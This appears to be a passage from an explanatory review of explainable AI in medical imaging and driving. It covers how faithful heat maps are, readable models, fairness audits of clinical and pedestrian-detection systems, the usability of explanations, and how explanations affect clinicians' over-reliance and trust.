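Researchers have since developed more careful tests. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared heat-map methods on a network that classified breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed small patches of each scan, starting with those the map ranked highest, and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. A lower score means a faster fall and a more faithful map. They also varied how they removed the patches, and the table compares painting them black with attention masking, which makes the network skip them.

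| Order of removal | Painted black | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

The heat maps did hardly any better than random order when the test used black patches, but all of them did better with attention masking, and two did much better than the rest. Poolpol and colleagues think black patches make a scan unlike anything the network has seen, so its confidence drops sharply whichever patches are missing. A company could therefore make its heat maps look useful or useless by choosing the test. The researchers also found that most methods highlighted the lesion in malignant scans, yet their scores differed considerably, so a doctor couldn't have identified the faithful ones by eye. The study covers one network, which classified only 57%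 of the test scans correctly, and the ranking might be different for a better one.

Chatbots that can read scans did worse. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested several of them with yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The study covered one small patch of the X-ray at a time to find which patches affected the answer, then compared the result with a heat map of the model's attention, the numbers that set how much it draws on each part of the input. For Google's MedGemma and two fine-tuned versions of it, the correlation between the two was between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second dataset it was slightly positive. The attention maps were almost no help in identifying which parts of the X-ray mattered.

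Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that models whose answers change less when the question is reworded also tend to use the image less. A model that ignores the scan will be perfectly robust to changes in it, so it would pass a consistency test, but covering parts of the image can expose the problem.

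Two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed the tests they took, and the researchers conclude that the chatbots' heat maps are at fault, not the tests. But the classifiers and chatbots differ less than this suggests. One classifier's maps put 20.9% of their weight inside the area that radiologists had marked, slightly less than the 21.4% for the best chatbot maps. When the researchers rebuilt images by restoring the most highlighted parts first, the same classifier scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for random order. That difference is statistically clear but too small to make the map a reliable guide to a single X-ray.

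### Recent tests on driving

Attention maps are also a popular way to show which road users affect a car's decisions. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) tested them in more than 80,000 simulated scenes, using counterfactuals to find which objects changed the car's driving. The maps missed some objects that mattered and highlighted others that had little or no effect. An attention map could therefore reassure a passenger that the car has detected a cyclist when the cyclist has no influence on its path.

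Even measuring faithfulness is difficult for pedestrian detection. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) examined heat maps for 600 pedestrians in PIE and JAAD, two sets of video recorded from moving cars. The main method, D-RISE, hides random parts of the picture and records how the detection changes. The faithfulness test was similar to the one for breast scans, but its score depended heavily on the detection's initial strength (correlations of 0.70 to 0.82). A weak detection has little strength to lose, so its map gets a good score almost regardless of what it highlights.

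Florez-Zela therefore compared only detections of similar strength. For medium-strength detections, the maps were still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD. So engineers who have checked their heat maps on one set of roads can't assume the maps will be as faithful on another, which is a problem if they want to use the maps to investigate failures in new places.

More basically, the study shows that explanations cover only what the system detects. Florez-Zela started with 6,000 pedestrians from each dataset. The detector, a general-purpose one with no extra training for driving, missed 27% of those in PIE and 21% of those in JAAD, even when very weak detections counted. The audit left these pedestrians out because there was no detection to explain. But they matter most for safety, and finding them takes a person or another sensor.

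### What has improved

Tests of heat maps have improved more than the heat maps themselves. Researchers now compare heat maps with random ones and check whether the way they remove parts of an image affects the result. They also have better reasons not to rely on users' opinions. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that people who expected a map to highlight something else may call it bad even when it correctly highlights a misleading cue. Developers can train a network so that its maps fall on the right region, but the title *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against assuming that this makes the maps more faithful. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still finds explanation methods in that field unstable and insufficiently validated.

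Tools for finding misleading cues have made clearer progress. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes using a program to sort thousands of maps into groups and find unusual ones, so that developers don't have to study the maps one at a time. This technique once revealed that a network recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. A person still has to decide whether each unusual group reflects a fault. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction back to specific regions of specific training images. In their experiments, this exposed misleading patches that conventional methods had missed.

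### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin thinks that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then be the same as the model and nobody would need the black box. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when. Engineers also have to check both the model and the explanation for faults.

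Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data such as age, blood pressure and test results, where each input already means something. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data. The readable pneumonia model that exposed the asthma problem was also at least as accurate as the less readable methods its makers tried.

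Rudin also offers a theoretical reason. Limited data often allow many different models to predict almost equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read. Finding it is hard, but a computer can search for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where size might be the number of rules and λ sets how much accuracy a shorter model is worth. With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

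These arguments are weaker for images, since a pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow, and adds up the similarities to reach a decision. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. Because the decision is computed from these comparisons, they are a faithful explanation of it, which a heat map may not be. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, so a radiologist could see that it had matched a shadow to an earlier tumour without knowing which features the match was based on.

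*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in *Science* in 2021, agrees with Rudin that explanations added to a black box can mislead, but it is less hopeful about replacing the black box. It suggests that many FDA-cleared devices use black boxes because people consider them better at tasks such as image recognition. It calls the black box "typically the most accurate" option, as quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Replacing it with a readable model that missed more cancers on scans would harm patients.

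Rudin's policy proposal largely avoids this dispute. It would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate a readable alternative is, so that hospitals could see what they would gain or lose. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, since it requires evidence on the point the two sides disagree about.

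A readable model can still be unreliable, because it can be overconfident or fail at a hospital with different patients. Rudin claims that the problem Zech and colleagues found would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model, or even with explanations of an unreadable one. That claim is too strong, because the hospital could be identified from most regions of an X-ray, and people noticed the reversed images only when they looked through the images by hand.

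### Finding faults and vouching for one decision

A developer can look at thousands of heat maps and needs only a clue about what might be wrong. If 50 maps out of 1,000 highlight a marker in the corner of the image, it is worth swapping some markers to see whether the output changes, even if the method often highlights the wrong region. A false clue wastes a few hours of work. Many organisations seem to use explanations mainly this way. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey which found that organisations often kept explanations for internal troubleshooting and didn't show them to users.

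A doctor has only one heat map of one patient and no time for experiments. A map that highlights the marker gives the doctor a good reason to look at the scan again, but one that highlights the lung is much less informative, because the network may have misread what is there or the method may only have traced an outline. Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher who worked on a 2022 comparison of heat maps, said they were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. The 2026 tests give little reason to change that conclusion.

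## Can explanations show whether a system is fair?

A system can be reliable on average and still fail one group of people far more often than another. Researchers define fairness in many ways, and two of these definitions are especially useful in medicine and driving because anyone with the right records can test a system against them.

### Two kinds of fairness

One definition asks for equal error rates. Among people who have a disease, the system should miss the same share in every group. This share is the miss rate:

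missed cases ÷ (missed cases + detected cases).

A full comparison also covers false alarms, the share of healthy people whom the system wrongly flags.

The other definition asks that a risk score mean the same thing in every group. If Y is what actually happens to a patient and R is the score, then

average of Y, given R, in group A = average of Y, given R, in group B.

A system can satisfy this and still have very unequal error rates. Suppose a program gives every patient a high or low score, and doctors treat only those with high scores. In both groups, 60% of patients with high scores and 10% of those with low scores are ill.

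| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 50 patients, 30 ill | 20 patients, 12 ill |
| Low score | 50 patients, 5 ill | 80 patients, 8 ill |
| Ill patients missed | 5 of 35 (14%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 20 of 65 (31%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Conversely, a program can have the same error rates in two groups but give less reliable warnings in one of them. Suppose another program detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups. If 50 of 100 people in group A are ill, it flags 40 ill people and 5 healthy ones, so 89% of its warnings are right. If only 10 of 100 people in group B are ill, it flags 8 ill people and 9 healthy ones, so 47% of its warnings are right.

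Better engineering can't remove this conflict completely. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, no imperfect system can fully meet both standards. Someone has to decide which standard matters more for the task, and no explanation of the system's outputs can settle that.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

In the 2010s, many US health systems used commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, these tools covered about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the effects of one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

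The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races near the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

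The algorithm did not use race as an input. The fault arose because its makers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including barriers to getting care and discrimination by doctors.

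Black and white patients with the same score had nearly the same costs. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The manufacturer could have honestly published these figures as evidence of fairness.

The researchers found the fault by auditing outcomes, comparing scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. They could trace the cause because, unusually, they also knew what the algorithm was trained to predict. An explanation method such as SHAP would have given race no weight. It might have given past costs a large weight, but that would have looked sensible in a tool for finding people who need a lot of care. A note in the documentation that "risk" meant cost would have been more useful, at least to a reader who knew that Black patients receive less care for the same illnesses.

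The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had done little to correct the scores. They made the final decisions about enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. If they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. If they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, it would have been 26.9%. Researchers have since tested whether explanations help clinicians resist deliberately biased advice, but these doctors had no such explanations.

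### Race in X-rays

Removing race from a model's inputs is even less effective when the input is an image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from datasets they had not trained on.

The researchers tried to find out how the networks did it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Removing information about bone density made little difference. In most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They still did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

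Heat maps didn't explain how the model made its predictions. Covering the regions they highlighted made the predictions worse, but the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above, and no region mattered consistently.

This shows that networks can learn to recognise race, but it doesn't show that a network trained to find pneumonia uses it. The ability may also vary with the kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found weaker predictions of race from heart ultrasound, and these seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients. For chest X-rays, developers can't stop a network from recognising race by deleting a column of data or covering a corner of the image. Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking performance by race, sex and age instead.

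### Which pedestrians detectors miss

If a self-driving car's detector misses some groups of pedestrians more often than others, those groups could be more likely to be hit. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the leading detectors of the time did clearly worse on children. Li, Chen and colleagues then tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023). They reported that the miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. King's College London publicised both results in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*.

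The skin-tone result did not last. Li and colleagues revised the paper, renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*, and gave these average miss rates:

| Pedestrians | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Male | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Female | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Light-skinned | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
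| Dark-skinned | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

In the revised figures, the detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often, but the average difference was not statistically significant by day or night. All 789 dark-skinned pedestrians came from one dataset. Other researchers have found detectors less precise for darker-skinned people in low light, so the evidence on skin tone is mixed. The evidence on age is much stronger, since every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. But the size of that gap at night is uncertain, because the only dataset made up entirely of night images had 68 children.

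The detector Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate for adults, 5.1%, but it missed 26.6% of children. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the picture. Their explanation doesn't make the gap acceptable, but it suggests that adding more children to the training data may not be enough to close it.

An audit can also miss a gap in performance if it covers only the usual categories. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, sorted 194,909 pedestrians in European cities by posture. Detectors did worse on people with their legs together or their arms straight, and on people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road. These studies tested research models on single images, so their miss rates are not those of a commercial car, which may combine several sensors and track people over time.

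Newer systems might detect a pedestrian and still treat that person worse than others. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested language and vision-language models on whether a car should yield. Every model's decisions were associated with pedestrians' characteristics, such as gender, ethnicity, disability and age, but the biases differed between models. Qwen-2.5-VL yielded more often to people with lighter skin, and studies have found the same bias in human drivers in the US. The models tested were general-purpose, and a statistically significant difference can be small.

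In all these studies, researchers found the gaps by counting results for each group. Heat maps would have left out the missed pedestrians.

### The claim that explanations promote fairness

Many researchers still expect explanations to make AI fairer. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists fairness as a benefit of explanations, on the grounds that they can uncover bias and so ensure fair decisions. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness.

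*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes how researchers used LIME on models that predicted whether young offenders would reoffend. The models relied largely on static variables, meaning facts that don't change over time, and the paper credits LIME with revealing their bias. This finding is useful, but it doesn't show that the models made more mistakes about one group than another, which would require comparing error rates.

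*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) examined claims in 175 articles that explainable AI can help with fairness. Many of the claims were vague about which kind of fairness they meant, gave no moral reason for choosing it, or overstated what the methods could do.

One common mistake is to treat a low weight on race or sex as proof that a model is fair. A low weight isn't sufficient, because other inputs can stand in for the attribute. The cost algorithm gave race no weight and still disadvantaged Black patients. Nor is it necessary, because a model may need to know someone's group to judge that person accurately. Deck and colleagues give the example of college admission tests. Some students can afford coaching and repeated attempts, so the same score may mean different things in different groups, and a model that ignores group membership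 may misjudge some applicants. (Anti-discrimination law may still restrict the use of such information.)

An explanation can also fail to reveal that a model uses a protected attribute. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) therefore warns that methods which explain a black box from outside cannot reliably certify it as fair.

### Unequal explanations

Explanations can themselves be unfair if they are more faithful for some groups than for others. Suppose a simple formula that imitates a black box matches its output for 95% of patients in a majority group and 80% in a minority. If the minority makes up a tenth of patients, the formula matches the black box for 93.5% of patients overall, which looks reassuring, but it fails to match four times as often for the minority. A doctor who uses the formula to check the black box will have a less reliable check for minority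 patients, even if the black box is equally accurate for everyone.

Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would change a decision, can be unequal too. One patient might have to lose 3 kilograms to qualify for an operation and another 15. Comparing error rates won't show whether patients in one group usually have to do more. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that researchers should study unfair explanations separately, since a system with fair outcomes can still give them.

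### Feeling fairly treated

Explanations can also change how fair a decision seems without changing the decision. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by Angerschmid and colleagues in which explanations raised people's trust and their ratings of fairness, even though the scenario suggested the model was unfair. In other research they cite, people judged fairness mainly by whether they liked the result, and tended to call an unfavourable decision unfair whatever the explanation.

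But when explanations helped people understand that a distribution was biased, people rated it as less fair. That is a good result if the bias is real. However, John-Mathews, whose experiment Deck and colleagues also discuss, found that providers who want to avoid complaints have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to expose unfair treatment.

Deck and colleagues conclude that people should see a system as fair only if it is fair. A hospital can survey patients before and after adding explanations to learn whether they feel better treated, but it also needs an audit to find out whether they are actually treated better.

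### What explanations add to an audit

Audits also have weaknesses. Auditors need data on group membership, a record of what happened to each person, and enough cases in each group. They also have to measure the right outcome, because an audit that compared only costs would have found no bias in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Audits are not routine either, and *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for regularly checking whether models in use produce biased results.

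Once an audit has found a gap, an explanation can help locate the variable responsible. Suppose a sepsis model misses 30% of cases in women and 15% in men, and an explanation method links much of the gap to creatinine, a blood marker that is usually lower in women. Engineers would not have to search through dozens of variables. They could adjust how the model uses creatinine for each sex, then repeat the audit to check whether the change had worked.

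Explanations can also give an affected person grounds to object. A Black patient who missed out on extra care couldn't tell from group averages whether her own score was wrong. If the hospital told her that the score predicted her medical bills, she could reply that her bills were low because she couldn't take time off work to see a doctor, and point to her diagnoses. However, Deck and colleagues found little guidance on designing explanations for people in her position, and proposals for what such explanations should contain have had little testing in practice.

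## What makes an explanation usable for the person who needs it?

A patient who wants to challenge a decision and an engineer who wants to find a fault need different explanations. The International Organization for Standardization allows for such differences in ISO 9241-11, which defines usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfyingly particular people can achieve particular goals in a particular setting. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they achieve the goal, efficiency is how little time and effort they spend on it, and satisfaction is how well the experience meets their needs and expectations.

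Suppose an AI system that reads scans shows a radiologist a heat map. The map is effective if it helps her accept more of the system's correct outputs or reject more of its wrong ones. It is efficient if she can use it in ten seconds instead of two minutes, and satisfying if she finds it helpful. A family doctor who rarely reads scans might get nothing from the same map.

An explanation can also be usable without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine heat maps that highlight punctuation whenever a classifier is wrong. These would help someone decide whether to accept the classifier's output, but would not help an engineer repair the classifier.

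### Measuring usability

Researchers can measure effectiveness by counting correct decisions and efficiency by timing them. They usually measure satisfaction with questionnaires. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by Hoffman and colleagues, people rate how far they agree that an explanation helps them understand how the software works, has enough detail and is useful for their goals.

Holzinger and colleagues developed the System Causability Scale with medicine in mind. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, including that they could change the level of detail on demand, needed no help to understand the explanations and received them in good time. Researchers divide the total by 50, so answering 4 throughout gives a score of 0.8.

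Both scales record opinions. A doctor could give an explanation full marks just after it had persuaded her to accept a wrong diagnosis.

*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies that tested explainable AI on people. It defines effectiveness as how well users think the system performs, and efficiency as how much time or effort they think it saves. Users' actual decisions and decision times go in a separate category. A system could therefore score well on this measure of effectiveness without helping anyone make better decisions.

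Only 26 of the 65 studies measured how useful or satisfying the explanation itself was. Just one of the 15 questionnaires on satisfaction with explanations was validated, meaning that researchers had checked that it measured what it was supposed to. Mangold and colleagues warn that people may like a system and do well with it without knowing how it works. The explanation may then be redundant, and a study that evaluates only the whole system won't reveal this.

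### Different people need different explanations

Developers tend to explain what they themselves find important. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next, whereas the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures.

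Some clinicians want to know about the system as a whole. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes a study by Cai and colleagues in which pathologists discussing an AI for diagnosing prostate cancer wanted to know what data its developers had trained it on and how cautious its decisions were. A one-page description could give them this information, which a heat map of a single slide could not show.

The need for explanation also varies with the case and the person's experience. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse said that moving a patient to another bed needs less explanation than diagnosing a pneumonia that resembles chronic lung disease. A senior nurse thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Only two interviewees mentioned experience, but the idea is plausible, and it creates a problem because inexperienced people may also be the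 least able to tell when an explanation is wrong.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin disease. Fluent explanations could persuade people of a wrong diagnosis, but the effect was much weaker in those with clinical training.

Patients may prefer a different kind of explanation from doctors. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study based on clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

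One possible reason is that a counterfactual can suggest an action. If a man learns that a program would have rated his risk of a stroke as low had his blood pressure been 15 points lower, he has a target. But the counterfactual describes the program, and lowering his blood pressure might reduce his real risk by more or less than the program's estimate. *Explainable AI in healthcare* points out that many people in health care need causal explanations, whereas explainable AI methods describe how models make predictions. A patient could easily mistake a description of the model for a causal explanation.

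Some patients may not want an explanation. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, clinicians discussed AI that interprets heart tracings, and one said that explaining results made patients more anxious "nine times out of ten". The clinicians generally thought patients wanted accurate systems and a human responsible for their care. However, these were doctors' impressions of their patients, and a doctor with little time has a reason to believe that patients would rather not hear more.

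### What blind passengers want to hear

A driverless car that shows its explanations on a screen excludes passengers who can't see the screen. For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups with 16 blind and low-vision people in Australia. Each group rode in a people carrier for about 50 minutes while discussing what they would want from a driverless one. The human driver didn't speak to them, to imitate automation.

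Most participants preferred to get information by voice, which many already used with phones and screen readers. Participants also handled objects that imitated touch signals, such as vibration and warmth, but these signals were of little use if people couldn't easily interpret or act on them.

Timing mattered as much as the choice of voice or touch. After the car braked hard, participants wanted to be able to ask what had happened. One recalled being reassured when a human companion explained that someone had pulled out in front of them. But they didn't want a running commentary. One said that constant information caused stress, and another felt almost mocked when told about a bicycle behind him, because he couldn't see it or do anything about it. Simply converting a display of every road user into speech could therefore annoy or upset blind passengers, even if the display reassures sighted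 ones.

Some of the most useful information had nothing to do with the car's driving decisions. Participants needed to know where the door handle was, exactly where the car had stopped and whether a pole was blocking the door.

Ma and colleagues suggest that blind passengers initially trust driverless cars more than sighted people do, because they already rely on drivers they can't see. But their study had no sighted participants, and before the ride they showed everyone a promotional video of a blind woman using a Waymo taxi. The evidence about what participants found irritating or useful is stronger, because they were commenting on a real journey in traffic.

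### The cost of checking

Even a well-timed explanation in the right form does nothing to prevent over-reliance if people don't use it to check the answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

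chance that the check reveals an error × cost of accepting the error > cost of checking.

An explanation helps if it makes the AI's answer much easier to check. Many experiments have found no benefit from explanations, and Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is partly because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one study, for example, participants had to judge an AI's calorie estimate for each ingredient in a meal to check its estimate for the whole meal.

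The formula also implies that people have less reason to check a more accurate AI. Suppose a check takes one minute and always reveals an error. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, a doctor finds one error for every five minutes of checking. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, each error takes 50 minutes to find. Those 50 minutes may be worthwhile if the error is a missed cancer, but a busy clinic may not have them.

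Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest, which was 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same information but were harder to follow, and they worked no better than no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong answer.

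The researchers then varied the reward. People relied on wrong answers less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In this study of 114 new participants, a highlighted path again reduced over-reliance in large mazes.

These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but mazes are unusually well suited to them. The path contains everything needed to check the answer, and anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A heat map on a lung scan shows a doctor where to look, but she still has to decide whether the spot is a tumour, which is most of the original task. A medical AI also couldn't easily mark its own errors as the blue path did, because a system that could detect where its reasoning had failed could have avoided the mistake.

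Doctors also seem to weigh whether an explanation is worth the time it takes to read. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician who treats people with HIV expected to open the explanation for a risk score only if the score conflicted with their own judgement. This is a sensible way to save time, but it offers no protection when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake.

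### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think for themselves before they see the AI's advice. Designs that do this are called cognitive forcing functions, and medicine already uses some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs for AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online.

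Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. It listed the foods it had recognised and gave reasons for its suggested replacements. Some participants saw all this immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the advice, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

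| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much better without the AI. The designs barely changed accuracy across all meals. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing therefore seems to have made people slightly more likely to reject good advice, which may be acceptable if following bad advice does much more harm.

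The experiment also complicates the idea that whether people check an AI's advice depends on how much effort checking takes. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. People could have noticed this in seconds by comparing its list with the photograph, yet most of those shown the advice straight away followed it anyway. Making a check easy may not be enough if people don't expect to find anything wrong.

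Buçinca and colleagues say that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Participants found these forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the simpler ones. But average ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower, and the differences could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

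The forcing designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped others. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. For everyone else, the increase from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

### Explanations people like and explanations that help

Asking users which explanations they prefer may be a bad way for a company to choose them. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. The physicians rated a written report combined with a box around the suspicious area highest for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet across the explanation methods, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

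Explanations can also affect trust more than evidence of performance does. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, found that explainability affected the trust ratings of 275 Spanish health professionals about six times as much as stated accuracy did.

Conversely, an explanation can improve people's decisions even when they don't report understanding the system any better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 272 people received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Telling participants its overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions. Showing them how it had performed on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The participants who saw these cases didn't report a better understanding of the system, so a questionnaire about understanding could have led designers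 to discard the most useful display.

### Minutes in a clinic, seconds in a car

A method that improves decisions in an experiment may take too long in a hospital. A 30-second wait before each of 60 scans would add half an hour to a radiologist's day. The hospital could require a first opinion only on difficult cases, but someone would have to identify them, and using the AI's confidence to do so would miss the cases in which it was confidently wrong. Staff may also most want advice when they have the least time to check it. One nurse interviewed about AI alerts wanted "a clear direction" at times of mental overload.

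A driver cannwait 30 seconds for an explanation, because at 50 kilometres an hour the car would travel more than 400 metres in that time. Even a sentence such as "Slowing down because the cyclist ahead is turning left" takes about four seconds to say, during which the car covers about 55 metres. A supervising driver who has to act needs a warning that shows where to look. The explanation can come afterwards, when it may help the driver decide whether to let the car handle similar situations.

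## Do explanations help clinicians and patients trust the right advice?

People tend to trust an AI system slightly more when it is more explainable. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies from many fields and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, which is only about 4%. If both follow a bell curve, about 56% of people whose system is more explainable than the median would have above-median trust, compared with 44% of everyone else.

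Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in the main text. "Weak" is right, because moderate correlations start at 0.3 on the scale they cite. The correlation also varies a great deal between studies, and they estimate that 78% of this variation (the I² statistic) reflects real differences rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation in most settings is between roughly 0 and 0.4, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

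Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. Someone who likes a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly, which would produce a correlation even if the explanations had no effect. The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured whether people relied on the right advice. Explanations and other aids improved people's reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

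Clinicians might do better than the novices in most of those experiments, because they can check an explanation against what they know about the disease.

### Early experiments with clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice biased AI advice. Clinicians reviewed the cases and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and these predictions made their diagnoses less accurate. Clinicians who also saw heat maps showing that the model relied on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease were not reliably more accurate than those who saw only the predictions.

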